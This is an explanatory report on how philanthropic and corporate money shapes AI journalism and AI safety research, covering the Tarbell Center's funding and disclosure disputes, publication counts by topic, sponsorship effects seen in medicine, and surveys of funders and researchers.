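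Tarbell also gives reporters $1,000 to $20,000 for single projects. In October 2026 it opened a much bigger fund for newsrooms, which Abu-Fadel (2026) describes in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000. Tarbell had given out about $400,000 in the previous four years, and in its 2025 appeal it had planned a $500,000 pilot for newsrooms.

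The first two grants were $250,000 to an NPR team that covers power and influence, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a new show about AI by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. The hosts own the show, while NPR licenses it and sells the sponsorship, according to NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026). Tarbell's priorities for the rest of the money include frontier AI companies, lobbying, AI in China and AI's "transformative potential", according to Roush's *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (2026).

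### Who funds Tarbell, and on what terms

Tarbell depends heavily on one donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records $26.0 million in grants between 2022 and 2026, of which Coefficient Giving provided $23.1 million, or 89%. Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million and the Future of Life Institute $150,000. The record omits Longview Philanthropy, which Tarbell lists among its donors of $1 million or more, according to Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, a hostile commentary from November 2026. Adding $1 million from Longview would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 86%.

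A single $16.8 million grant from Coefficient Giving in February 2026 makes up nearly two-thirds of the recorded funding. It was larger than everything Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety projects in 2025, but less than a quarter the size of the latest grant to Redwood Research. The Coefficient Giving grant weakens the complaint that donors neglect AI journalism.

Tarbell promises that donors have no say in its work and that it has no say in its fellows' stories. It names everyone who gives more than $10,000, asks host newsrooms to disclose its support, and refuses money from frontier AI companies. Some organisations set a lower threshold for naming donors, such as Citizens Count, whose *Donor Transparency Policy* promises to name anyone who gives $5,000 a year. Paying for coverage of a chosen subject is normal in nonprofit news. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy* includes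 Institute for Nonprofit News standards that allow such gifts but require the newsroom to keep full authority over what it publishes.

Tarbell's ban on company money doesn't cover people who own shares in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, though Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit in 2025. The firewalls also don't limit Tarbell's choice of people, and Tarbell decides who is on the list of candidates before editors interview them.

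In September 2026 Tarbell returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive of FTX's sister trading firm. The money was about 0.1% of Tarbell's recorded funding, so returning it is weak evidence of how Tarbell would handle a disagreement with Coefficient Giving.

### How older foundations pay for news

Older American foundations often support news organisations without choosing a subject for them. In 2023, 22 foundations started Press Forward, which plans to spend more than $500 million on local news over five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Local News Heal a Divided Country?* (2023). The Knight and MacArthur foundations promised $150 million each. When Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion for public broadcasting in 2025, Knight gave $10 million to start an emergency fund. The fund has since raised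 about $87 million and helped 186 radio stations, according to Boston 25 News' *Public Media Co’s bridge fund for nonprofit radio stations turns from rescue*.

Press Forward's budget averages $100 million a year, nearly four times what Manifund records for Tarbell over its whole history. General support lets editors choose their subjects, so they weigh an investigation of an AI company against stories about schools and courts. Tarbell's money ensures that somebody covers AI, but it also gives a few donors some influence over how much of the news is about AI.

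The eBay founder Pierre Omidyar has funded expertise that reporters can draw on. Between 2017 and 2022 his Luminate fund, along with Reid Hoffman and the Knight and Hewlett foundations, gave $26 million to an AI ethics and governance programme at MIT and Harvard, according to a 2023 article on ABC News. Manifund records almost exactly the same amount for Tarbell. A reporter can quote such researchers without taking money from their funders, but still needs an employer willing to pay for the story.

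### Transformer's story about its own funder

Transformer is Tarbell's own publication. It had just over 6,000 subscribers in September 2025 and was aiming for 40,000. In March 2026 it published *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which discussed the groups that might receive the money or advise the donors. Several of these groups had ties to Transformer, and the writer disclosed the ties in brackets where each group was named.

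| Party in the story | What the note disclosed | Gifts to Tarbell by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Primary funder of Transformer | $23.1m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Has donated to Tarbell | $1m or more |
| Jeff Kaufman, who had written about the likely donations | Has donated to Tarbell | $10,543, with Julia Wise |

These notes help a reader judge particular passages. The story calls Coefficient Giving's service for large donors "a tempting opportunity", and a reader who knows who funds Transformer can discount the praise. The story also repeats an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests and won't fund her group for that reason. The inclusion of this accusation is some evidence that Coefficient Giving didn't control the story.

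The notes are less informative about amounts. They describe Longview and Kaufman in the same words, although Longview has given Tarbell over 90 times as much. The note on Coefficient Giving also doesn't mention the $16.8 million grant made the month before.

Transformer would still have had a conflict of interest if its disclosure notes had been fuller. It had an interest in the donations because, if Anthropic's staff gave their money through Coefficient Giving or Longview, either one could pass more of it to Tarbell. Readers also couldn't learn from a note about a question the writer chose not to ask, or a source who refused to talk to a publication with that funder.

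Other publications that cover philanthropy have the same difficulty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote the 2023 article on ABC News. The article describes grants by the Ford and MacArthur foundations and discloses that both support the Chronicle.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. The nonprofits thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell.

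Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but didn't object to the reporting itself. NBC added a note about the connection. People familiar with NBC's arrangement, who wouldn't discuss it on the record, told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. Crosson answered that OpenAI was attacking the reporting to avoid dealing with its findings.

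OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the gift. The institute supplied only about 0.6% of Tarbell's recorded funding, which makes influence on the story unlikely, but readers couldn't judge that without the disclosure. Tani thought editors should be cautious about hosting reporters paid by a group with a point of view, but he also credited the fellows with scoops, including some critical of Anthropic. His employer, Semafor, had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

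The Washington Examiner made a broader objection, based on a review that found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent subjects of the 2025 fellows' articles. Crosson replied that fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. The review didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also often write about regulation. The subjects it considered slanted included cheating and the energy use of data centres, which aren't special concerns of Tarbell's donors.

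### The coverage of Jensen Huang

A bigger dispute began in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia after news outlets reported that he had had an affair with an executive whom some US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The commentator behind Amuse on X counted seven current Tarbell fellows with bylines or credits on the story within four days. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, had called on Huang to resign.

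The critics also pointed to Tarbell's donors, and the two largest recorded ones have ties to Anthropic. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which Nvidia has fought. Transformer promises to disclose its funding when it covers its funders. Nvidia isn't a funder, and Hashim's article carried no funding note, according to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026).

Seven bylines are weak evidence of a campaign, because the New York Times broke the story with six reporters, none of them Tarbell's, and any AI reporter would have wanted to cover it. Mowshowitz argues in *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang* that senators from both parties were angry about what Huang had actually done.

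Some of the funded coverage looks overstated in hindsight. On *Machine Gods*, Roose suggested that the affair might be the most significant intelligence operation since the Cold War. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had no conclusive evidence that Beijing had directed the executive, and Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. But Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang testimony row* reported that Huang then admitted under oath that the executive had unmonitored access to his devices in China.

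Amuse on X makes a better argument, that a donor who helps choose reporters can influence coverage without editing their stories. The commentator applied for a Tarbell grant and was rejected, as were several acquaintances who were neutral or favourable towards AI. A handful of rejections is weak evidence, but Tarbell's recruiting gives the argument some support. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, a notice on a forum for effective altruists, called journalism a neglected career among people who want to reduce AI risk and suggested that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Someone who applies in order to reduce AI risk may write accurate stories but choose different ones from a reporter who doesn't share that concern.

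Disputes like these can't show whether philanthropy has changed AI coverage as a whole. They come to light because somebody complained, so they don't show how often funded reporters produce uncontroversial work. A better test would have readers compare fellows' articles with those of unfunded AI reporters at the same newsrooms, without knowing who had paid for which. It would also include what each newsroom published before its fellow arrived. Even then, researchers would miss the stories that editors turned down. With only 24 fellows at work, Tarbell could also change one newsroom a great deal without much effect on national coverage.

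### Company access and licensing deals

AI companies can also influence reporters, who need interviews and early access to new models, by denying both to critics. Company employees may also be afraid to talk. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews about extreme AI risk, mostly with people who had left the companies. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz says this is because current staff face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. When current staff won't talk, reporters have to rely on official statements or on former employees, whose knowledge soon goes out of date.

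Reporters can also have personal ties to the companies. While interviewing an adviser to Anthropic on *Machine Gods*, Newton told listeners that his fiancé works at the company.

Many publishers also have money at stake. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said in WUWM's *Why some journalists are adding AI to their toolkit* that news organisations that charge for their work would probably regard training AI on it as theft. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023. Other publishers, including News Corp, sold licences. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued the company's 2024 deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. That yearly amount is nearly twice the total Manifund records for Tarbell since 2022.

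A publisher that licenses its content to OpenAI has a reason not to offend the company, and one that is suing it has a reason to make it look bad. These incentives don't prove that an editor changed a story, but the sums are large enough that concerns about Tarbell's influence should extend to these deals too.

OpenAI also funds journalism. In September 2026 it pledged $10 million, up to half of it in software credits, to a programme that places AI fellows in local newsrooms (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program*). Tarbell's newsroom fund is the same size but pays for reporting on AI, whereas OpenAI's gift helps newsrooms use AI. A newsroom that builds its tools with OpenAI's credits may find it expensive to switch to another provider later.

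Time and Vox Media, The Verge's parent company, signed licensing deals with OpenAI in 2024, and both Time and The Verge have hosted Tarbell fellows. A reader considering how funding might affect either publication's coverage of OpenAI would have to take into account both the licensing deal and the fellowships.

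## Publication studies of company and university research

Researchers may choose subjects that suit whoever pays them. Their papers are public, so outsiders can count how many papers companies and universities publish on each subject. These counts are good evidence about topics, but they rarely cover what the papers conclude.

### How to count papers

Researchers doing a publication study first have to decide which papers to include. The simplest choice is everything that certain conferences accepted, since computer scientists publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva gathered 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Other studies start from organisations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on a list of 35 laboratories and some individual authors. Such a list can pick up papers that never appeared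 at a conference, but it misses any professor the compilers hadn't heard of.

A language model then usually sorts the papers by topic, using their titles and abstracts. Silva had a second model repeat part of the sorting, and the two agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all. A human reader judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed and chose the first model's label for 96.

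The definition of safety can change the totals far more than sorting errors do. Silva counted 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Roytburg and Miller covered many of the same conferences and found almost equal numbers, 2,874 on safety and 2,959 on ethics. Their broader definition of safety included work on explaining models' decisions and on robustness (keeping a model reliable when its inputs are unusual).

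The last step is to decide which institutions to credit for each paper. Suppose a paper has four authors, the first at OpenAI and the other three at universities. Delaney and colleagues, who went by the first author, would count it as an OpenAI paper. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors, so OpenAI would get a quarter of the credit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* labels a reference as industry-affiliated only if an AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors, so this paper wouldn't qualify.

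Some records don't list the authors' employers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) checked samples of these papers by hand and concluded that the gaps mostly came from incomplete records and didn't hide a large group of company papers.

### What the counts miss

Companies don't publish everything they learn. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons: a safety method may also improve a competitor's model, foreign governments could learn from it, and writing papers takes time. They consider interpretability fairly harmless to publish, whereas details of a defence could help attackers get past it. Interpretability may therefore make up a larger share of a company's papers than of its research, and work on defences a smaller share.

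The share of papers with at least one industry author has also fallen at five AI conferences from a peak between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was withholding more of its research. A company that publishes fewer safety papers may be doing less safety work or disclosing less of it.

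Counts of conference papers miss most policy research, because policy researchers often write reports, private memos, law articles or books, which machine-learning conferences don't publish. Only 21 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count were mainly about policy and governance, yet Jason Green-Lowe's staff count showed that many people do such research full-time.

Omitting one paper's citations can substantially change a company's total. Strauss and colleagues' data leave out about 13,000 citations to a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

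### Topics at companies and conferences

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. More than 60% were about human feedback or interpretability. Silva's newer count covers conferences rather than companies, but some of the categories are similar enough for a rough comparison.

| Topic | Three companies, 2022 to July 2024 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
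|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and related training | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.1% |
| Risks when AI systems interact | 0% | 0.9% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% | 0.1% |

The last three topics in the table account for only 24 of the 2,182 conference papers. This is some evidence that universities don't do the technical work that companies neglect. However, the conference column includes papers by company staff, and some research on these topics may appear as reports or website posts instead.

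Safety research lacks variety even though there are many papers. The number of accepted safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the growth came after 2023. That year's AI safety debate and the money that followed may have drawn many people into the field, but most of them chose the same few topics.

### Research on harms after release

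Strauss and colleagues compared 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. With credit divided among authors, these made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

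They then searched all the generative AI papers, including those that weren't about safety, for words connected with eight high-risk subjects. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table shows the number of matching papers for five of the subjects, and their share of each group's total.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
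| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did, and about misinformation at a third of the universities' rate. We would expect roughly this pattern if companies favor research they can profit from, since paying customers notice invented facts, while misinformation often harms people who never paid for the chatbot.

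The numbers are small, though, and the keywords were crude. The search for medical papers used "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a study of patients who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis. Strauss and colleagues say that companies "severely neglect" risks after release, but universities did only a little better. The researchers also examined the papers on testing more closely and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with models in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

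They blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts preventing extinction ahead of reducing everyday harms. A count of papers can't separate these two causes, because a researcher who sincerely thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger would choose many of the same topics as one whose manager wants a chatbot that follows instructions better.

### Which papers other researchers cite

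Company papers get far more citations than university papers, averaging 78 against 22 in Strauss and colleagues' data. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked at funding instead of employers. They identified the funders of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by reading the acknowledgements.

| Who funded the paper | Papers | Median citations |
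|---|---|---|
| At least one company | 4,801 | 86 |
| Public or nonprofit funders only | 25,190 | 44 |
| No funder named | 19,820 | 10 |

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with no named funder. These percentages are misleading because each group had a different threshold. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, one with public or nonprofit funding needed 893, and one with no named funder needed 380. The medians are a fairer comparison, but they don't show that company funding caused the citations. Companies may fund researchers who were already well known, and company-funded papers often introduce software that other researchers then have to cite.

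Company-funded papers cited one another about 2% more than other papers cited them. Papers in the other two groups had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group, although the study's title also describes company-funded papers as more insular. Company-funded papers fell from 11% of the total in 2020 to 9% in 2022, but the true share is probably higher because authors sometimes forget to name a funder. The study covers AI research in general and ends before most of the growth in safety papers.

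### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-author links in AI safety and ethics research stay within one of the two camps, though both study harm from AI. They searched 102,329 conference papers, kept 6,442 on safety or ethics, and linked any two people who had written a paper together. They left out people with only one paper in the set.

Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the two camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Prolific authors connect everyone in the network, so most of this dependence has little to do with the divide. Stronger evidence of a divide is that only 17% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

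The two camps also overlap, since 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had written papers with keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller suggest that separate conferences, university departments and funding streams keep the camps apart. They collected no funding data, so the role of funding is a guess.

### What steers university researchers

Tenure requirements limit professors' freedom to choose what they study. American universities commonly give a new professor about six years to earn tenure, which in computer science means publishing at respected conferences. A briefing that persuades a regulator to change a rule may take as long as a paper and count for much less toward tenure. Roytburg and Miller describe serious professional disadvantages for anyone who crosses between fields, because reviewers from one field may not value the methods of the other.

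Limited computing power makes some topics more practical than others. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities especially well, because researchers can do it without the largest models and it produces publishable papers. A doctoral student can download an open model, study its internal activity and have a result in time for the next deadline. Grant calls, such as AI Forge in the United States, often favour the same kind of work. Unsurprisingly, then, interpretability is the largest topic in Silva's count.

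Automated tests have similar advantages. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on them and only about 1% studied people. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that difference comes from Silva's definitions, which put most research on social bias under ethics. Silva's main concern was racism, and only eight of the safety papers mentioned race.

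Academics lack the data they need to study harm from AI models after release, and a bigger computing budget wouldn't provide it. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies have records of how users and models interact, reports of safety incidents and internal test results. Partnerships with universities typically restrict access and let the company approve what the academics publish. By Silva's count, 0.8% of safety papers and 4.8% of ethics papers used evidence from deployed systems. Ethics researchers have long studied such systems, so their low figure suggests that lack of interest isn't the only obstacle.

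Some academics get around the problem by talking to company staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to use AI responsibly, 87% of which had academic authors. Most of the studies relied on interviews or workshops with practitioners, and few used observation or experiments. Interviews need no computing power, but employees may not know about a problem or may not be free to discuss it.

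Chesterman and Loy argue that universities can't compete with companies at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and acting as a check on private interests. That would suit academics with tenure, who can annoy a company with less risk to their jobs, but even they can't check a closed model without data. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of usage records and accredited auditors deeper access, with legal protection for companies and researchers. This would help professors study released models, though their careers would still depend on publishing the results.

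### When funding changes conclusions

A funder can influence what researchers conclude as well as what they study. The sponsorship effect is a tendency for research to favour the interests of whoever paid for it. The best evidence for this effect comes from medicine, where many teams test similar products and readers can compare their results.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64% of its maker's studies to find the same. The standard checks for poor methods didn't explain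 the difference. According to TranspariMED (2017), a sponsor can get this result without faking data by choosing how to frame the question and by reporting only the favourable findings.

The effect looks larger in research on sugary drinks. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013) examined 17 reviews of whether these drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, so there were 18 conclusions in all. Two researchers classified them without knowing who had funded the reviews.

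| Authors' ties to the food industry | Found a link to weight gain | Found no clear link |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 5 |
| No | 10 | 2 |

Reviewers with industry ties were five times as likely as independent reviewers to find no clear link, though with so few reviews, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 19. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues thought it less likely that the independent researchers were the biased ones, because the largest and best trials in children supported a link.

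*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covered 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre and found no significant connection between funding and conclusions. But 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 that had other funding. This made industry-funded trials 1.26 times as likely to be positive, almost the same ratio as in drug research. With only 11 trials in the second group, chance could explain the difference, so the study is weak evidence for or against a sponsorship effect.

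These results may not fully apply to AI. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that much less is known about the effects of funding on basic science than on clinical trials. It's obvious which result of a drug trial would favour the maker, but often unclear which result of interpretability research a company would prefer. The comparison with drug trials fits better for tests of whether a company's safeguards work or whether its chatbot harms teenagers.

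*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies already shape research in these ways. Most of its examples come from social media. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10% of the time. Later, Meta and outside academics studied whether leaving the platform affected voting in the 2020 American election. They found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump. The probability of chance alone producing a result that strong was 1.5% before they corrected for testing many outcomes and 7.6% afterwards. They called the result not significant, although it would have met the well-being study's 10% threshold.

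The election researchers followed good practice by correcting for many tests. The problem is the looser standard for benefits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate an argument and didn't measure how common such choices are. An AI company could similarly publish only the tests its safeguards passed. None of the counts of AI papers would show this, because they classify papers by topic and not by whether the findings suit the company.

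### Selection or influence

Funded researchers can reach conclusions more favourable to their funder even if nobody changes their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for when a company funds people who already hold views favourable to it and doesn't interfere with their work. The money helps them publish more and win promotion, which makes their views more prominent.

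Suppose 100 researchers study a safeguard, and half of them think it works. A company funds 30 of the believers and 10 of the doubters, and everyone writes a paper saying what they think. Then 75% of the funded papers are favourable, compared with 33% of the unfunded ones. A study that compared only the published papers would find a large sponsorship effect, even though the company hadn't changed anyone's conclusions.

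Philanthropic funders can select people too. Coefficient Giving has no product to protect, but familiarity with its outlook probably helped applicants for its governance grants. The Omidyar Network and two other foundations also funded work critical of companies, a study by Strauss and colleagues that recommends more outside access to companies' data. The foundations may simply have chosen researchers who already held that view.

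A lottery could separate influence from selection. A funder would choose at random among applicants it rated about equally. A few years later, readers who didn't know who had won would judge how favourable each person's papers were to the funder's interests or views. Since chance decided who got the money, a consistent difference between winners and losers would be evidence of influence. To measure selection, the readers would compare what successful and rejected applicants in the ordinary process had written before applying.

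Even this design could mistake influence for selection, because applicants may adjust their views before applying. Some rejected applicants may leave the field and publish nothing. The experiment would also need many researchers working on similar questions, and AI safety is still a small field. Outsiders couldn't run it alone, because funders seldom disclose whom they rejected.

Which safeguards are worth having depends partly on whether funders influence researchers' work or select researchers who already agree with them. A rule against interfering with researchers' work can reduce influence, but it doesn't address selection. To address selection, researchers need access to funders who disagree with one another.

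## Surveys and interviews with funders and researchers

Several people have asked funders and researchers what they value and what holds them back. Respondents don't have to spend money in line with their answers, so what they say may differ from what they do. The answers still help distinguish between two possible explanations for a shortage of policy grants, that funders think little of policy work or that they lack the time to assess it.

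### What a policy analyst is worth in researchers

For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of different kinds of help. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses and excluded the rest, mostly because the respondents failed a comprehension question. Commenters discussed MATS's sixth cohort as its latest, which dates the survey to about 2024.

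The unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher of ordinary quality from a programme like MATS. Someone might answer, for example, that one new AI journalist was worth two new researchers. Respondents also valued a gift of $1 million to a smart grantmaker who shared their values, and the median answer made each researcher worth $125,000. Commenters worked out several ratios between the median answers, which imply these values:

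| What respondents valued | Worth in researchers | Worth in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 | $87,000 |
| Typical technical researcher | 1 | $125,000 |
| Typical AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| Good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 | $1.9m |
| US AI policy 5 percentage points better | 65 | $8.1m |

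Respondents valued journalists slightly more than technical researchers, and academics much more, so they don't seem to look down on everything outside technical research. The figure for academics is hard to interpret, though, because one reader couldn't tell whether it covered only professors or also doctoral students.

Commenters objected most strongly to the policy figures. One, who admitted bias, found it implausible that improving the AI policy of a government with a $6 trillion budget could be worth only $8.1 million. The blogger mostly agreed, but noted that the best AI think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million and seem influential, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. The wording also matters, because "5 percentage points better" meant moving the expected policy from the 50th percentile of possible outcomes to the 55th. Someone who thinks policies near the middle are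 about equally good would pay little for that change.

Another commenter objected that the survey compared people with very different qualifications. A typical technical researcher has about five years of research and work experience, but one of the two policy profiles had much less and the other much more. The survey left out someone who has worked in government long enough to know how it runs but has no special connections. The commenter thought one such person was worth more than ten of the typical policy people, whom the commenter valued at less than half the median of 0.7 researchers. Ten times half that median is 3.5 researchers. This is one person's guess, but a fairer profile could have moved policy staff from the bottom of the table to above the journalists.

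A donor who values journalists more than researchers might still reasonably fund researchers first, because they can be cheaper to train. A commenter familiar with MATS estimated that one more place costs roughly $20,000 to $25,000, about a fifth of what respondents thought a researcher was worth. Tarbell pays most of its fellows at least $75,000, half of what respondents thought a journalist was worth. This comparison overstates MATS's advantage, because other organisations have often paid for part of a fellow's earlier training, the last person admitted may be weaker than the average one, and Tarbell's fellows spend most of their year producing journalism.

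Leaders in the field leaned much further towards policy in February 2026. Before an invitation-only summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), the organisers asked attendees to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were among the most popular of 14 options. Only 15% of the 58 people who answered picked technical safety research, which came tenth.

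The organisers invited people from a fairly narrow circle, so the result doesn't represent everyone who works on AI risk. It also doesn't show that attendees thought technical research mattered less, since they could value it highly and still want the next dollar to go elsewhere after a year in which Coefficient Giving's technical grants had more than tripled. But the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field's leaders see no need for more advocacy.

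### Why few safety researchers study people

Money and time also limit what researchers do once they have chosen a field. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) looked at why research on AI safety and ethics so rarely involves human participants. In Silva's earlier count of conference papers, only about 1% of safety papers studied people.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mainly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The sample included 32 technical researchers, 25 governance researchers and 26 sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. The other ten worked on normative questions, such as what AI systems ought to value. About 71% of the sample worked in universities.

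Participants rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Effects on their careers averaged only 0.9. Participants in every discipline thought human research would be more useful to their work than their current use of it suggested.

A study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of times as much as a computational paper. One interviewee had designed such a study, which would have cost about $300,000, but had to give it up after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Each figure comes from one person and is not an average, and two other interviewees said their laboratories supported them well enough.

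Training affects what researchers consider useful evidence. Participants rated methods with and without human subjects for four risks, including the loss of human skills and human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated methods with human subjects 0.74 points higher than those without, and technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher. For milder, more distant risks, the estimates imply that technical researchers slightly preferred methods without human subjects. More money for human studies would therefore help, but some researchers would still choose a benchmark.

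Bo and colleagues also blame the way funders describe their grants. They cite OpenAI's Superalignment grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, both of which focused on technical alignment. They think this wording discourages people from writing proposals for human studies. This is plausible, since a psychologist who reads a call for alignment research may see nothing to apply for, but the survey didn't test it. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funders become more open to sociotechnical work.

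Everyone who ran the study does human research, and the people who agreed to interviews were probably sympathetic to it. The survey also included few company researchers. The study is therefore better evidence of what stops willing academics from running human studies than of how many people in AI safety would run them if they had the money.

### How a shared outlook formed

Well before the recent growth in grants, the AI safety community had its own ways of teaching newcomers which problems mattered. Ahmed and colleagues traced them in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

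They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about humanity's future. Wanting to reduce the risks, the student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. No funder tells the student what to think, but donors can pay for the campus group, career advice and prizes, so their money can influence what people want to work on years before anyone applies for a grant.

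Ahmed and colleagues thought the FTX Future Fund's money had strengthened the community in 2022 and brought the community's ideas to a much wider public. The ideas kept spreading after the fund collapsed. By then, members held jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could still influence debates about AI.

Some insiders had similar worries. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the community had made, their answers included insularity, a lack of independent thought and neglect of policy. Both studies describe the field when it was much smaller than it is today, so they are more useful for explaining how its priorities formed than for describing its current members. Some of the divide remains, however. A governance researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues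 thought the 2026 conference still leaned towards safety over ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence".

### A shortage of grantmakers

In memos, attendees of the February 2026 summit broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money. Coefficient Giving says that it, too, is short of staff rather than money. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If he hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

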